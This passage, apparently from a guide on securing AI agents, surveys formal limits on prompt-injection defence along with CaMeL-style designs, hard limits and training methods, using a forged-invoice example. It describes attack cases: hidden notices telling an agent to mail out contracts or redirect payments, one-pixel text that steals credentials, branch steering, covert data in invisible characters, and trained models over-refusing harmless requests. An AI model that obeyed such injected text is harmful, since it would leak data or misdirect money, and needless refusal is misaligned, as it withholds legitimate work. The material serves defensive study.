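The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) says in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected in the comments that the paper Schneier links to is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove that injection is unpreventable. The reader accepted that models which work on a single stream of tokens may always be open to some confusion, but thought other architectures might not be. The same objection applies to most of the formal results that people cite in this debate.

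**Training.** Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it. They describe the trained model P as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the small weight of the bad source. When a prompt contains a sentence typical of P₋, the model's next words shift towards P₋. If the sources differ enough, each such sentence increases the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋ by at least β on average. A long enough prompt can therefore overcome any α above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that the attacker needs no more than about

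(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, where ε is how far the model's average behaviour may remain from the bad source's. They estimated that log 1/α was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for Llama models and two kinds of behaviour. With ε = 0.01, that gives between one and seven sentences.

The theorem assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and that its outputs split into two distinguishable sources. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such sources from a real model, so they used specially trained models as stand-ins. The theorem is about jailbreaking and doesn't carry over easily to injection, because it rates each sentence by its content, not by who wrote it.

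**Filtering by meaning.** Companies also try to block forbidden content with filters that judge what a text means. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permissible. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Detecting malicious programs is still very hard in practice.

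Their other result covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, and that the filter can't determine which encodings the user knows. Any harmless-looking output could then be a forbidden one in encoded form, so a consistent filter has to block everything or nothing. The user in this scenario is trying to get forbidden material out of the model, which again is misuse, not injection, but the reasoning partly applies to data theft. If an injection makes the accounts-payable agent encode a contract before mailing it out, a filter that looks for contract language may not detect it. Current models sometimes make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, so a model on its own may not be able to apply every encoding, but one that can run programs comes closer.

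**Fast filters.** Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter that runs much faster than a model can't fully protect it. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

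The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography, and that the filter's designers can query the model but not inspect its weights. Most importantly, it shows only that some models are impossible to protect in this way. Ball and colleagues built their example for this purpose and admit that it may behave in a contrived way. They address harmful content, but injection detectors often share the weakness they exploit, because companies want a detector to cost much less than the agent it protects.

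**Rewriting the input.** Of these results, only the one in *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses defences against prompt injection. It covers "wrappers", programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. A wrapper cannot simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe. If someone changes a safe prompt little by little until it becomes unsafe, the prompt crosses a border between the two. The wrapper leaves every prompt on the safe side unchanged, and continuity prevents it from suddenly making a large change at the border, so some prompt exactly on the border must also pass through unchanged.

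The assumptions leave out most real products, because Bhatt and colleagues exclude detectors that reject a prompt outright, blocklists, checks on the model's output, training and human review. A prompt on the border is only just unsafe, and proving that clearly unsafe prompts get through requires further conditions. Text also doesn't change smoothly, since one word replaces another with nothing in between. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a complete wrapper must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which a company would accept if one of them was an attack.

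None of these four results shows that every agent is vulnerable to injection, so Schneier's reader was right to ask for a better proof. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's trade-off comes closer to Schneier's claim because it covers agents that act on other people's words, whatever their architecture. If "the general case" means an agent that must act on claims it cannot check, Schneier is right. But the trade-off doesn't rule out a guarantee for an agent with a narrower job.

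### Small changes to images

An attacker can try many more small changes to an image than to a text, and the malicious image patches showed that some of them work. To guarantee that no such change will succeed, a defender needs a proof that covers all of them. Certified defences provide proofs, but only for changes below a certain size, and an attacker can make larger ones.

Randomised smoothing, a method by Cohen and colleagues that Bhatt and colleagues list among earlier results, shows where the limit comes from. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and lets a classifier vote on them. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, no change smaller than

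R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Turning a single pixel from white to black changes three colour values by 1 each, a change of size √3, or about 1.73. The certificate therefore doesn't cover even one such pixel, let alone a printed sentence. It also doesn't cover the image patches, even though people can barely see them. On an image of only 224 by 224 pixels, changing a seventh of the colour values by 25 steps out of 255 is a change of size about 14.

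A defender could increase R by adding more noise. To cover that one black pixel at the same p, σ would have to be about 0.74, or three-quarters of the range from black to white. That much noise would hide small print.

A certificate guarantees that the output will stay the same for every change smaller than R. Adding a line of print to an invoice alters many more pixels than changing one digit of an account number, so an R large enough to cover the added line would also cover the changed digit. The agent would then have to give the same answer for both account numbers, which would make it useless for reading documents, though the same limitation may be acceptable in a classifier that tells cats from dogs.

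Optimised pixel changes are arguably a minor threat to this agent, since making them usually requires the weights of the model or a closely related one. The company could also remove the direct route from pixels to the model by discarding the picture and passing on only the text extracted by a separate program. This may well be worth doing, but the extracted text would still include any notice printed on the invoice, and the model could still act on it.

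### What a guarantee could still cover

A new architecture might one day guarantee that a model never mistakes an outsider's text for its user's command. The agent would then not obey the notice on the forged invoice, which asked it to send out a contract. But it would still need evidence from another source to determine whose bank account is genuine.

Restricting the task can give guarantees with existing models. The strictest restriction is to limit the agent to a list of pre-approved outputs. Glukhov and colleagues describe this as ruling out unexpected outputs but making the agent much less useful. An agent that may only answer "match", "no match" or "send to a clerk" can still give the wrong answer, but it can't write a contract into an email.

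*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies a milder restriction to web pages. The software hides the parts of a page that outsiders could have written. Some tasks, such as filtering a shop's products for pink shirts, don't need those parts, so the agent never sees them. For tasks that do, such as reading reviews, a separate model reads the hidden text and may return only an answer of a fixed type. A number, for example, can't carry a new instruction to the agent, but it can still be wrong. The CaMeL design similarly keeps untrusted content away from the part of the system that plans tool calls.

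*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a security result for one such design. The agent follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted, and a separate program, the monitor, allows or denies each tool call. Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. This standard permits intended disclosures, such as an assistant sending its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, if that is its job.

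Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is secure in this sense if its monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back. This holds whatever the agent's plan is and whichever injected instructions the model obeys. In one example, an agent looks up a private account number, reads an email and shows its user a summary. An injection in the email tells the agent to open a web address that contains the account number, but the call fails because the agent lost its web tool when it opened the email. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, an injected call may get through first.

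A computer has checked the proof, but the theorem applies only if each injection triggers at most one tool call and the point at which the model follows the injection does not depend on the secret data. It also assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent remains useful, since a monitor that denied every call would satisfy it.

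Dongol's theorem doesn't cover the accounts-payable agent as it stands, because the agent's model chooses each tool call as it goes. The company could rebuild the agent around a fixed plan that removes its mail tool before it opens the first invoice, so that a hijacked model couldn't mail a contract to anyone. The payment is harder to protect, because the theorem covers leaks and paying the wrong account may not leak anything. The agent also has to read the invoice before anyone can draft the payment, so the plan can't remove the payment step once the invoice is open. Checking the account number against the one on file would still stop a wrong payment, but when a supplier really has changed banks, someone has to confirm the change by phone.

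## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A hard limit is a restriction that permissions or ordinary code enforce whatever the model outputs, such as removing the mail tool before the agent opens an invoice. A prompt instruction never to email contracts does not qualify, because the model may not follow it. The team sets hard limits so that even an attacker who controls the agent can do only tolerable damage.

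### Three rules for combining tools

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication in one agent. An attacker can then plant an instruction that makes the agent find private data and send it out. External communication is the easiest of the three to overlook, because stolen data can be hidden in any web address that a tool requests, including the address of an image that the chat window loads or a link that the user clicks. One connector to GitHub, where programmers store code, combined all three capabilities. It could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes that exposed that code. Willison lists more than a dozen products with such flaws, most of which the vendors fixed by blocking the route used to send data out.

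Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is similar but covers more kinds of harm. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Including "changes state" makes the rule broader than Willison's, because an agent can delete a file or draft a payment without sending data to anyone. Meta also lets an agent switch properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

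Privilege dropping applies Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. When the agent reads something, its permissions drop to those of whoever wrote it. After opening a stranger's email, it may do only what the company would let a stranger do. If it has read material by several authors, it keeps only the permissions they all share.

The three rules give different answers for different versions of the accounts-payable agent.

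| Version of the agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads invoices, opens contracts, drafts payments and sends mail | Fails | Needs supervision | Fails |
| Reads invoices, opens contracts and drafts payments, but can't send mail or reach the web | Passes | Needs supervision, because drafting a payment changes state | Fails, because outsiders may not draft payments |
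| Tells a supplier, signed in to the company's portal, when its own invoice is due for payment | Fails | Needs supervision | Passes, because the supplier may know this |
| Reads one invoice and returns its number, supplier and amount to ordinary code | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Willison's rule addresses data theft, so it permits the second version, even though that version could still draft a payment to a thief. The data isn't perfectly safe either, because the short reference on a bank payment could hold a few characters of a contract. Privilege dropping is the only rule that permits the third version without supervision, but it depends on knowing who the author is. An email in a supplier's name may not come from the supplier, so a forged invoice could get the supplier's permissions when it should get a stranger's.

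Strict privilege dropping would also make the original agent useless after its first email of the day. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in systems that label data by secrecy and trustworthiness. If the labels can only become stricter, the software blocks harmless steps or leaves the agent unable to continue once it has read unvetted data. APPA adds controlled ways to recover, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded test episodes. A simpler remedy for accounts payable is to start a new session for each invoice, which also prevents one supplier's invoice from affecting another's.

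### How CaMeL processes an invoice

The rules restrict which tools an agent may combine, whereas the CaMeL design allows a risky combination but controls how data moves between the tools. CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by label, as in "display summary 1", without reading them.

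Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this pattern and designed CaMeL in 2025 to close it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. The privileged model never sees the notes, so an attacker can't change its plan. But the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in them, and an injection can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

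CaMeL adds a program that tracks where each value came from and checks it before use. The system would handle the forged £8,400 invoice as follows.

**The plan.** The clerk asks the agent to process the day's invoices. The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which might look like this:

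```
for scan in new_invoices():
    bill = quarantined_model("Extract the details", scan)
    order = find_order(bill.order_number)
    if bill.amount == order.amount:
        draft_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
    else:
        send_to_clerk(scan)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It passes the scan to the quarantined model, which must return a fixed set of fields. The model reads the notice in small, pale type, and if it follows the notice, it returns the thief's account number. It can't send out the contract, because it has no mail tool and no line of the program sends mail.

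The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. It tags the account number and the amount as coming from an emailed invoice, and anything the program computes from them inherits that tag.

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's policy for that tool. A sensible policy for payments requires the account number to match the supplier's record. The thief's number doesn't match, so the interpreter blocks the payment or refers it to the clerk.

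The two attacks fail for different reasons. The contract is safe because the planner fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions, so untrusted content can't add a step to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. The payment is a legitimate step with a false detail, so only the policy stops it.

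The company can also get its policies wrong. *SPA* (2026) notes that guarantees based on detailed records of where data came from depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. If the company's policy required only that the account number come from the invoice the clerk had selected, the forged number would satisfy it.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tests a similar defence, a monitor that checks both the tool an agent calls and the source of details such as the recipient. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time without the checks on details. In a separate test, the monitor accepted five of 285 unauthorised calls, all from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. CaMeL, which treats the user's request as trusted, would have the same problem if a clerk copied an attacker's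 account number from an email into a request.

### CaMeL's results and costs

AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers most often use for CaMeL, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software. Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on it and on three other benchmarks. The table gives their results with the model Qwen3-max. Attack success is the percentage of attack cases in which the attacker achieved their goal, and the last two columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

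| Benchmark and main threat | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in tool results | 21.2 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 43.1 |
| ASB: tool results and stored memory | 40.2 | 10.4 | 71.5 | 45.3 |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3 | 35.2 | 62.4 | 40.1 |
| MCPTox: instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1 | 12.3 | 67.2 | 44.4 |

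CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed about a third fewer tasks. The attacks that succeeded on MCPTox probably exploited the design's assumption that tool descriptions can be trusted. The privileged model has to read these descriptions to write its program, so an outsider who writes one can influence the plan. The company should therefore write its own descriptions instead of accepting the tool supplier's.

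In another rerun, CaMeL lost even more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Other papers report better results. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% from the original work, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent. The reruns used different models and setups, and were done by researchers promoting rival defences, so they may not have got the best out of CaMeL. The team should expect to lose some tasks and measure how many on its own invoices.

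CaMeL is also slow. On 200 AgentDojo cases, Li and colleagues measured an average of 81.7 seconds per case, compared with 6.3 seconds without a defence. The delay would annoy someone using a chatbot, but it matters much less when a company pays invoices once a day. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that multi-agent systems completed many fewer tasks when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and generally slightly fewer still when the protection was extended across the group.

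The zero on AgentDojo came from attacks that didn't adapt to CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a different defence that also works outside the model, and measured attack success rates of 2.6% under an adaptive attack and 4.2% under a fixed one. These results are preliminary and not peer reviewed, and the paper leaves CaMeL for future work. If CaMeL's interpreter works correctly, an adaptive attacker still couldn't add steps to a program, but might get past the policies or manipulate the values that legitimate steps use.

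Some tasks don't suit CaMeL because the necessary steps appear only in the untrusted content. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) sorts requests into three types: those that specify everything, those that name the action but leave details to be read from a document, and those that tell the agent to do what a document says. Attacks on the defences tested succeeded much more often with the third type. A planner can write the program in advance for "Process this invoice", because the request names the action and only the details are missing. It can't do so for "Deal with the emails from suppliers", where the actions depend on what the emails say, so the company should divide that job into specific requests or leave it to a clerk.

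### The harms that remain

An injection can still make the quarantined model return false information. If the program asks for a summary of each invoice, the summary might falsely state that the supplier confirmed its new account by phone. A clerk who believes it may change the supplier's record, and the payment policy will then accept the thief's account number. Tallam and Miller describe a similar problem, in which a summary repeats a hidden instruction and the reader carries it out. The company can reduce this risk by showing the clerk the original invoice and labelling the summary as unverified.

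The attacker can also choose among the program's existing branches. In the example, the program drafts a payment or calls a clerk depending on the amount on the invoice, so the attacker can choose between them by changing that amount. If the program looks up the account by supplier name instead of taking it from the invoice, the attacker can't supply an account number, but a false name could still send the money to the wrong supplier, though a genuine one.

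The program's behaviour may leak information even if no forbidden value leaves the system. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that fetches a web page a secret number of times. Each request is harmless, but whoever runs the website can count the requests and learn the number. The accounts-payable program can avoid this leak by never contacting an outside website in a loop that depends on contract data. Errors and timing can reveal information in similar ways.

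### What simpler designs give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six restrict what an agent can do and are meant to stop untrusted input from triggering any harmful action once the agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an injection can still do |
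|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody planned for, and any use of the results | Nothing through outside content, which the model never reads |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing course when it finds something unexpected | Alter the details of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
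| Map-reduce | Separate copies of a model each read one document and return a restricted answer, which code or another model combines | Tasks that don't divide neatly by document | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model reads untrusted content, and another uses the results by reference | Planning based on what the content says | Falsify the text or value behind a reference |
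| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps appear only in the content | Falsify the values that the program uses, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Adjusting the answer to the user's exact words | Act through the retrieved results, if an outsider wrote them |

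Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply map-reduce to an agent that searches a set of files for invoices and emails them to an accounting department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that makes the model answer yes, but could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice.

Their email assistant shows what an attacker can still do when an agent's plan is fixed. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email using information from recent messages. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the assistant search for more sensitive information and hide it in the reply as invisible characters. The recipient and the steps are still the ones the user expected. If the accounts-payable agent has to answer suppliers, it is safer for ordinary code to insert an invoice number and a date into a standard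 letter, because that leaves no free text where a contract could be hidden.

### Agents that work from screenshots

A payment tool has a named field for the account number, so a policy can check it. But agents that operate a computer through its screen issue commands such as "click at this point", which could open an invoice, approve a payment or follow an advertisement, depending on what is there. These agents normally take a new screenshot after every action to choose the next one, so untrusted content can influence every step. If the planner isn't allowed to see the screen, it can't tell where a button is or whether a cookie notice is covering it.

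Foerster and colleagues got round this by having the planner, which can't see the screen, write a program in advance with branches for many possible screens. At each stage, a quarantined vision model describes the screenshot, another check compares the description with a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the program takes the matching branch. The planner never sees the results. The programs are long, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo.

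They tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. Of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected agent completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when it had five attempts. The paper's headline result is the 57%, but an agent that pays bills can't make five attempts and keep the best one, so the first-attempt figure is more relevant. A stronger planner would probably do better, since the choice of planner affected the results much more than the choice of vision model.

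The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. However, the protected agent had three attempts, while the unprotected agent appears to have had one. Both scores also count as successes 30 tasks that the software can't grade. Without those tasks, the protected agent completed 15.0% on its first attempt, compared with about 17.7% for the unprotected one. That is a small loss for a guarantee that no injection can add an action to the plan, and the protected agent used only 1.88 times as many tokens.

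An attacker can still manipulate which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Many plans routinely include a step to dismiss such notices, so the vision model located the fake one, and the click led to the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's HTML stopped this attack in one type of advertisement but not in another. Having a second model check the first also failed against optimised pixel changes. The researchers left out CaMeL's policies because a policy can't be used to assess a click without information about what is under it.

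The accounts-payable team can avoid much of this problem by drafting payments through a tool with named fields and never through the bank's website. If the agent still needs a browser for supplier portals, that browser should run separately, without access to the mailbox, the contracts or the payment system, so that a wrong click exposes only what the browser can reach.

### Credentials, allowlists, caps and sandboxes

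Most hard limits are older than language models, and they often fail because of how somebody set them up.

**Narrow credentials.** OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling what it is allowed to do there. The accounts-payable agent should have its own account. That account should let it draft payments but not approve them, and read only the contract of the supplier it is dealing with. A common mistake is to run the agent under a clerk's login or a shared department account, which gives it approval rights and access to years of mail. Another is to grant wide access during testing and forget to withdraw it, just as Tymshare's compiler kept its extra permission after that permission had become dangerous.

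If the model knows the password for a supplier portal, it can type that password into a fake sign-in page. A password manager prevents this if it fills in each password only at the address on file and the agent can't change that address.

**Destination allowlists.** An allowlist names the only places to which an agent may send data. It is easy to make one too broad. An entry for a popular file-sharing service also lets the agent send data to an attacker's account there, and an entry for a supplier's whole email domain allows mail to every mailbox in it. Blocking uploads but allowing page requests still lets data out, because a web address can carry it. Some teams exempt internal email, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injected message could ask an employee to approve something dangerous.

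A list must also cover every component that can reach the network. Willison reports that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in type one pixel high. These instructions led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's files and send them to a malicious website through a separate browser agent. Limiting the main agent's network access would not have stopped this unless the limit also applied to the browser agent.

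The payment system has to enforce the spending cap, and a limit on each payment isn't enough. With a cap of £10,000 per payment and no daily limit, forty false drafts could cost £400,000. The system should also count payments per supplier and convert currencies before it compares amounts. The risk owner should decide how much money to allow.

**Sandboxes.** A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the computer. If the agent opens attachments or runs code in a sandbox, a malicious file can damage only the sandbox. But a sandbox doesn't stop the agent from misusing tools it is allowed to use. Tallam and Miller note that an agent with permission to send mail from a sandbox can still send out sensitive data. Sandboxes also fail when someone copies passwords or a signed-in browser profile into them, or leaves them connected to the company network.

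### OpenAI's logged-out and Lockdown modes

One of the two ready-made sets of limits OpenAI offers is logged-out mode, in which the agent in its Atlas browser visits websites without the user's signed-in sessions. OpenAI recommends this mode for tasks that don't require an account. A hijacked agent then can't read the user's webmail or buy something through a shopping account. In Meta's terms, the agent lacks property B, access to sensitive systems or private data. The protection weakens if the user signs in to a site during the task or pastes private data into the request. Logged-out mode also doesn't block any internal company websites that open without a password to anyone on the office network.

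OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter setting that mainly restricts the ways data can leave. It limits web browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off or restricts images in responses, file downloads, Agent Mode, Deep Research and live connections to other services. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise and similar plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

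Lockdown Mode makes it harder to steal data, but a cached page can still contain an injection that makes ChatGPT give a false answer. Some work depends on apps, so administrators can allow particular apps and particular actions within them. An exception that lets ChatGPT search a mailbox is much safer than one that also lets it send mail. If an administrator allows a whole app without checking its actions, Lockdown Mode may still appear to be on while data can leave through the app.

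The accounts-payable agent couldn't do its job in Lockdown Mode, but the team can build similar limits around it. A quarantined model reads each invoice in a new session and returns only the supplier's name, the order number, the amount and the account number. Ordinary code looks up the supplier, checks the order and drafts a payment only to the account on file. If the invoice gives a different account number, a clerk phones the supplier on a known number. Replies use standard letters and go only to addresses on file. No model that has read an invoice can open a contract.

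With these limits, the forged invoice can't obtain a contract, and it can't redirect a payment unless someone changes the supplier's record. A hijacked model could misread an amount, pick the wrong supplier or flood the clerks with false alarms. It could also fail to report that an account number has changed, in which case the money would go to the supplier's old account.

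## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Hard limits reduce the damage a hijacked model can do, but they don't make hijacking rarer. Model providers try to make it rarer by training models to carry out the user's request and ignore instructions from outsiders. The model needs some signal to tell the two apart, and the earliest methods put that signal in the prompt.

### Marking untrusted text

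Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, requires no training. The application alters untrusted text before the model reads it, and the operator's instructions explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey any text altered this way. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) tests three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the marks appear throughout the document. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

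Hines and colleagues tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, more than half of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded when its task was to summarise the document. Delimiters roughly halved the success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes decoding the text, so they recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4. They advised against delimiters because more effective methods are also easy to implement, and warned that an attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can insert them too.

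These were simple, fixed attacks on models that are now old. Datamarking also can't mark a scanned invoice, because a picture has no space characters to replace. The company could mark the text that an OCR program extracts, but if it also gave the model the picture, the notice would still arrive unmarked.

### Ranking instructions by source

Spotlighting relies on the model obeying a rule written in the prompt. Providers have since tried to train the rule into the model's weights, using the role tags that chat models already have. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the operator's instructions first, the user's second, and anything a tool returns below both. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones.

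For instructions that fit together, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict, which would be too strict for an agent that has to follow a setup guide. The trained model resisted attacks much better but sometimes refused harmless requests.

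OpenAI has since updated the method. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four levels: system (the model provider's rules), developer (the operator's), user and tool. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that the levels above still allow, and Cᵢ the set that would satisfy level i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Read literally, this rule would not stop a model from following the notice on the forged invoice. The model can process the invoice and also send out the contract, so the two instructions conflict only if a higher-level instruction forbids sending contracts. The operator should therefore state such prohibitions explicitly, even though a trained model may ignore the notice without them.

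Each training task consists of a high-ranked rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether the response followed the rule. A second model, without safety training, writes the lower-ranked message. It tries the message on the model being trained, sees whether the attack worked, and revises it until it stops or runs out of attempts. After this training, GPT-5 Mini resisted 100% of a fixed internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%. On a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, its score rose only from 88% to 91%.

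A model can also score well by refusing whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness score from 0.773 to 0.613. Even the full training weakened the model's chat answers, which beat those of an older model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

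A four-level instruction hierarchy gives a stranger's email and a file from the company's contract store the same rank, because both are tool results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five levels and heavier penalties for more serious violations.

Ranking works only if the application labels its content correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because training makes the model give more weight to any content with a privileged tag. If the accounts-payable software pastes an invoice into the clerk's message, the model will treat the notice as part of the clerk's request, and the training may make the attack more likely to succeed.

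### Reserved markers and rotated tokens

An outsider can forge ordinary delimiters, but two research methods from 2024, StruQ and SecAlign, prevent this. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), both reserve special tokens to mark the boundary between instructions and data, and a filter deletes those tokens from untrusted text. StruQ then trains the model to answer the real instruction in examples that contain injections.

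*SecAlign* (2024) also uses the wrong answer. For each input x that contains an injection, the training data include a response y₊ to the real instruction and a response y₋ to the injected one. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a response, π₀ is that probability before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as y₊ becomes more likely relative to y₋. Nobody has to label the responses by hand, because whoever builds the example knows which instruction is the injection. With Llama 3 8B, the strongest attack tested succeeded 8% of the time.

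*May I have your Attention?* later broke defences of this kind with attacks tailored to the models' architecture. SecAlign's developers have since used an improved version of the method to train a 70-billion-parameter open model. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) extends preference training by generating both the preferred and rejected responses automatically, using a Python program for each instruction.

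ASIDE marks every token of the data by rotating its vector 90 degrees, whereas reserved tokens mark only the edges of the data. The rotation can turn each pair of numbers (a, b) in the vector into (−b, a), which preserves the vector's length and adds no parameters to the model. *ASIDE* reports lower success rates for both direct and indirect injection in tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The tests covered only single exchanges, where it is clear what counts as data. It is less clear whether an agent's own notes about an invoice count as data when the agent reads them ten steps later. Customers of a closed model can't add ASIDE, because it changes how the model processes its input.

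### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks chosen because they work against it. In its ideal form, the developer looks for weights θ that

minimise E[ maxₐ L(θ; x, a) ],

where x is a task, a is an injection, and L is large when the agent obeys the injection or fails at the task. The expression therefore asks for good performance against the worst possible injection for each task. Nobody can search all possible injections, so developers use the worst ones they can find, and the quality of the training depends on the attacker that finds them.

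OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. One email from 2025 discussed a company restructuring and claimed that the reader's AI assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked 50% of the time in tests with one particular user request.

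In December 2025, OpenAI described how it finds prompt injection attacks against the agent in its Atlas browser. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. In this method, the model tries many approaches, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. This suits the problem because an attack may take dozens of steps, and its success is clear only at the end.

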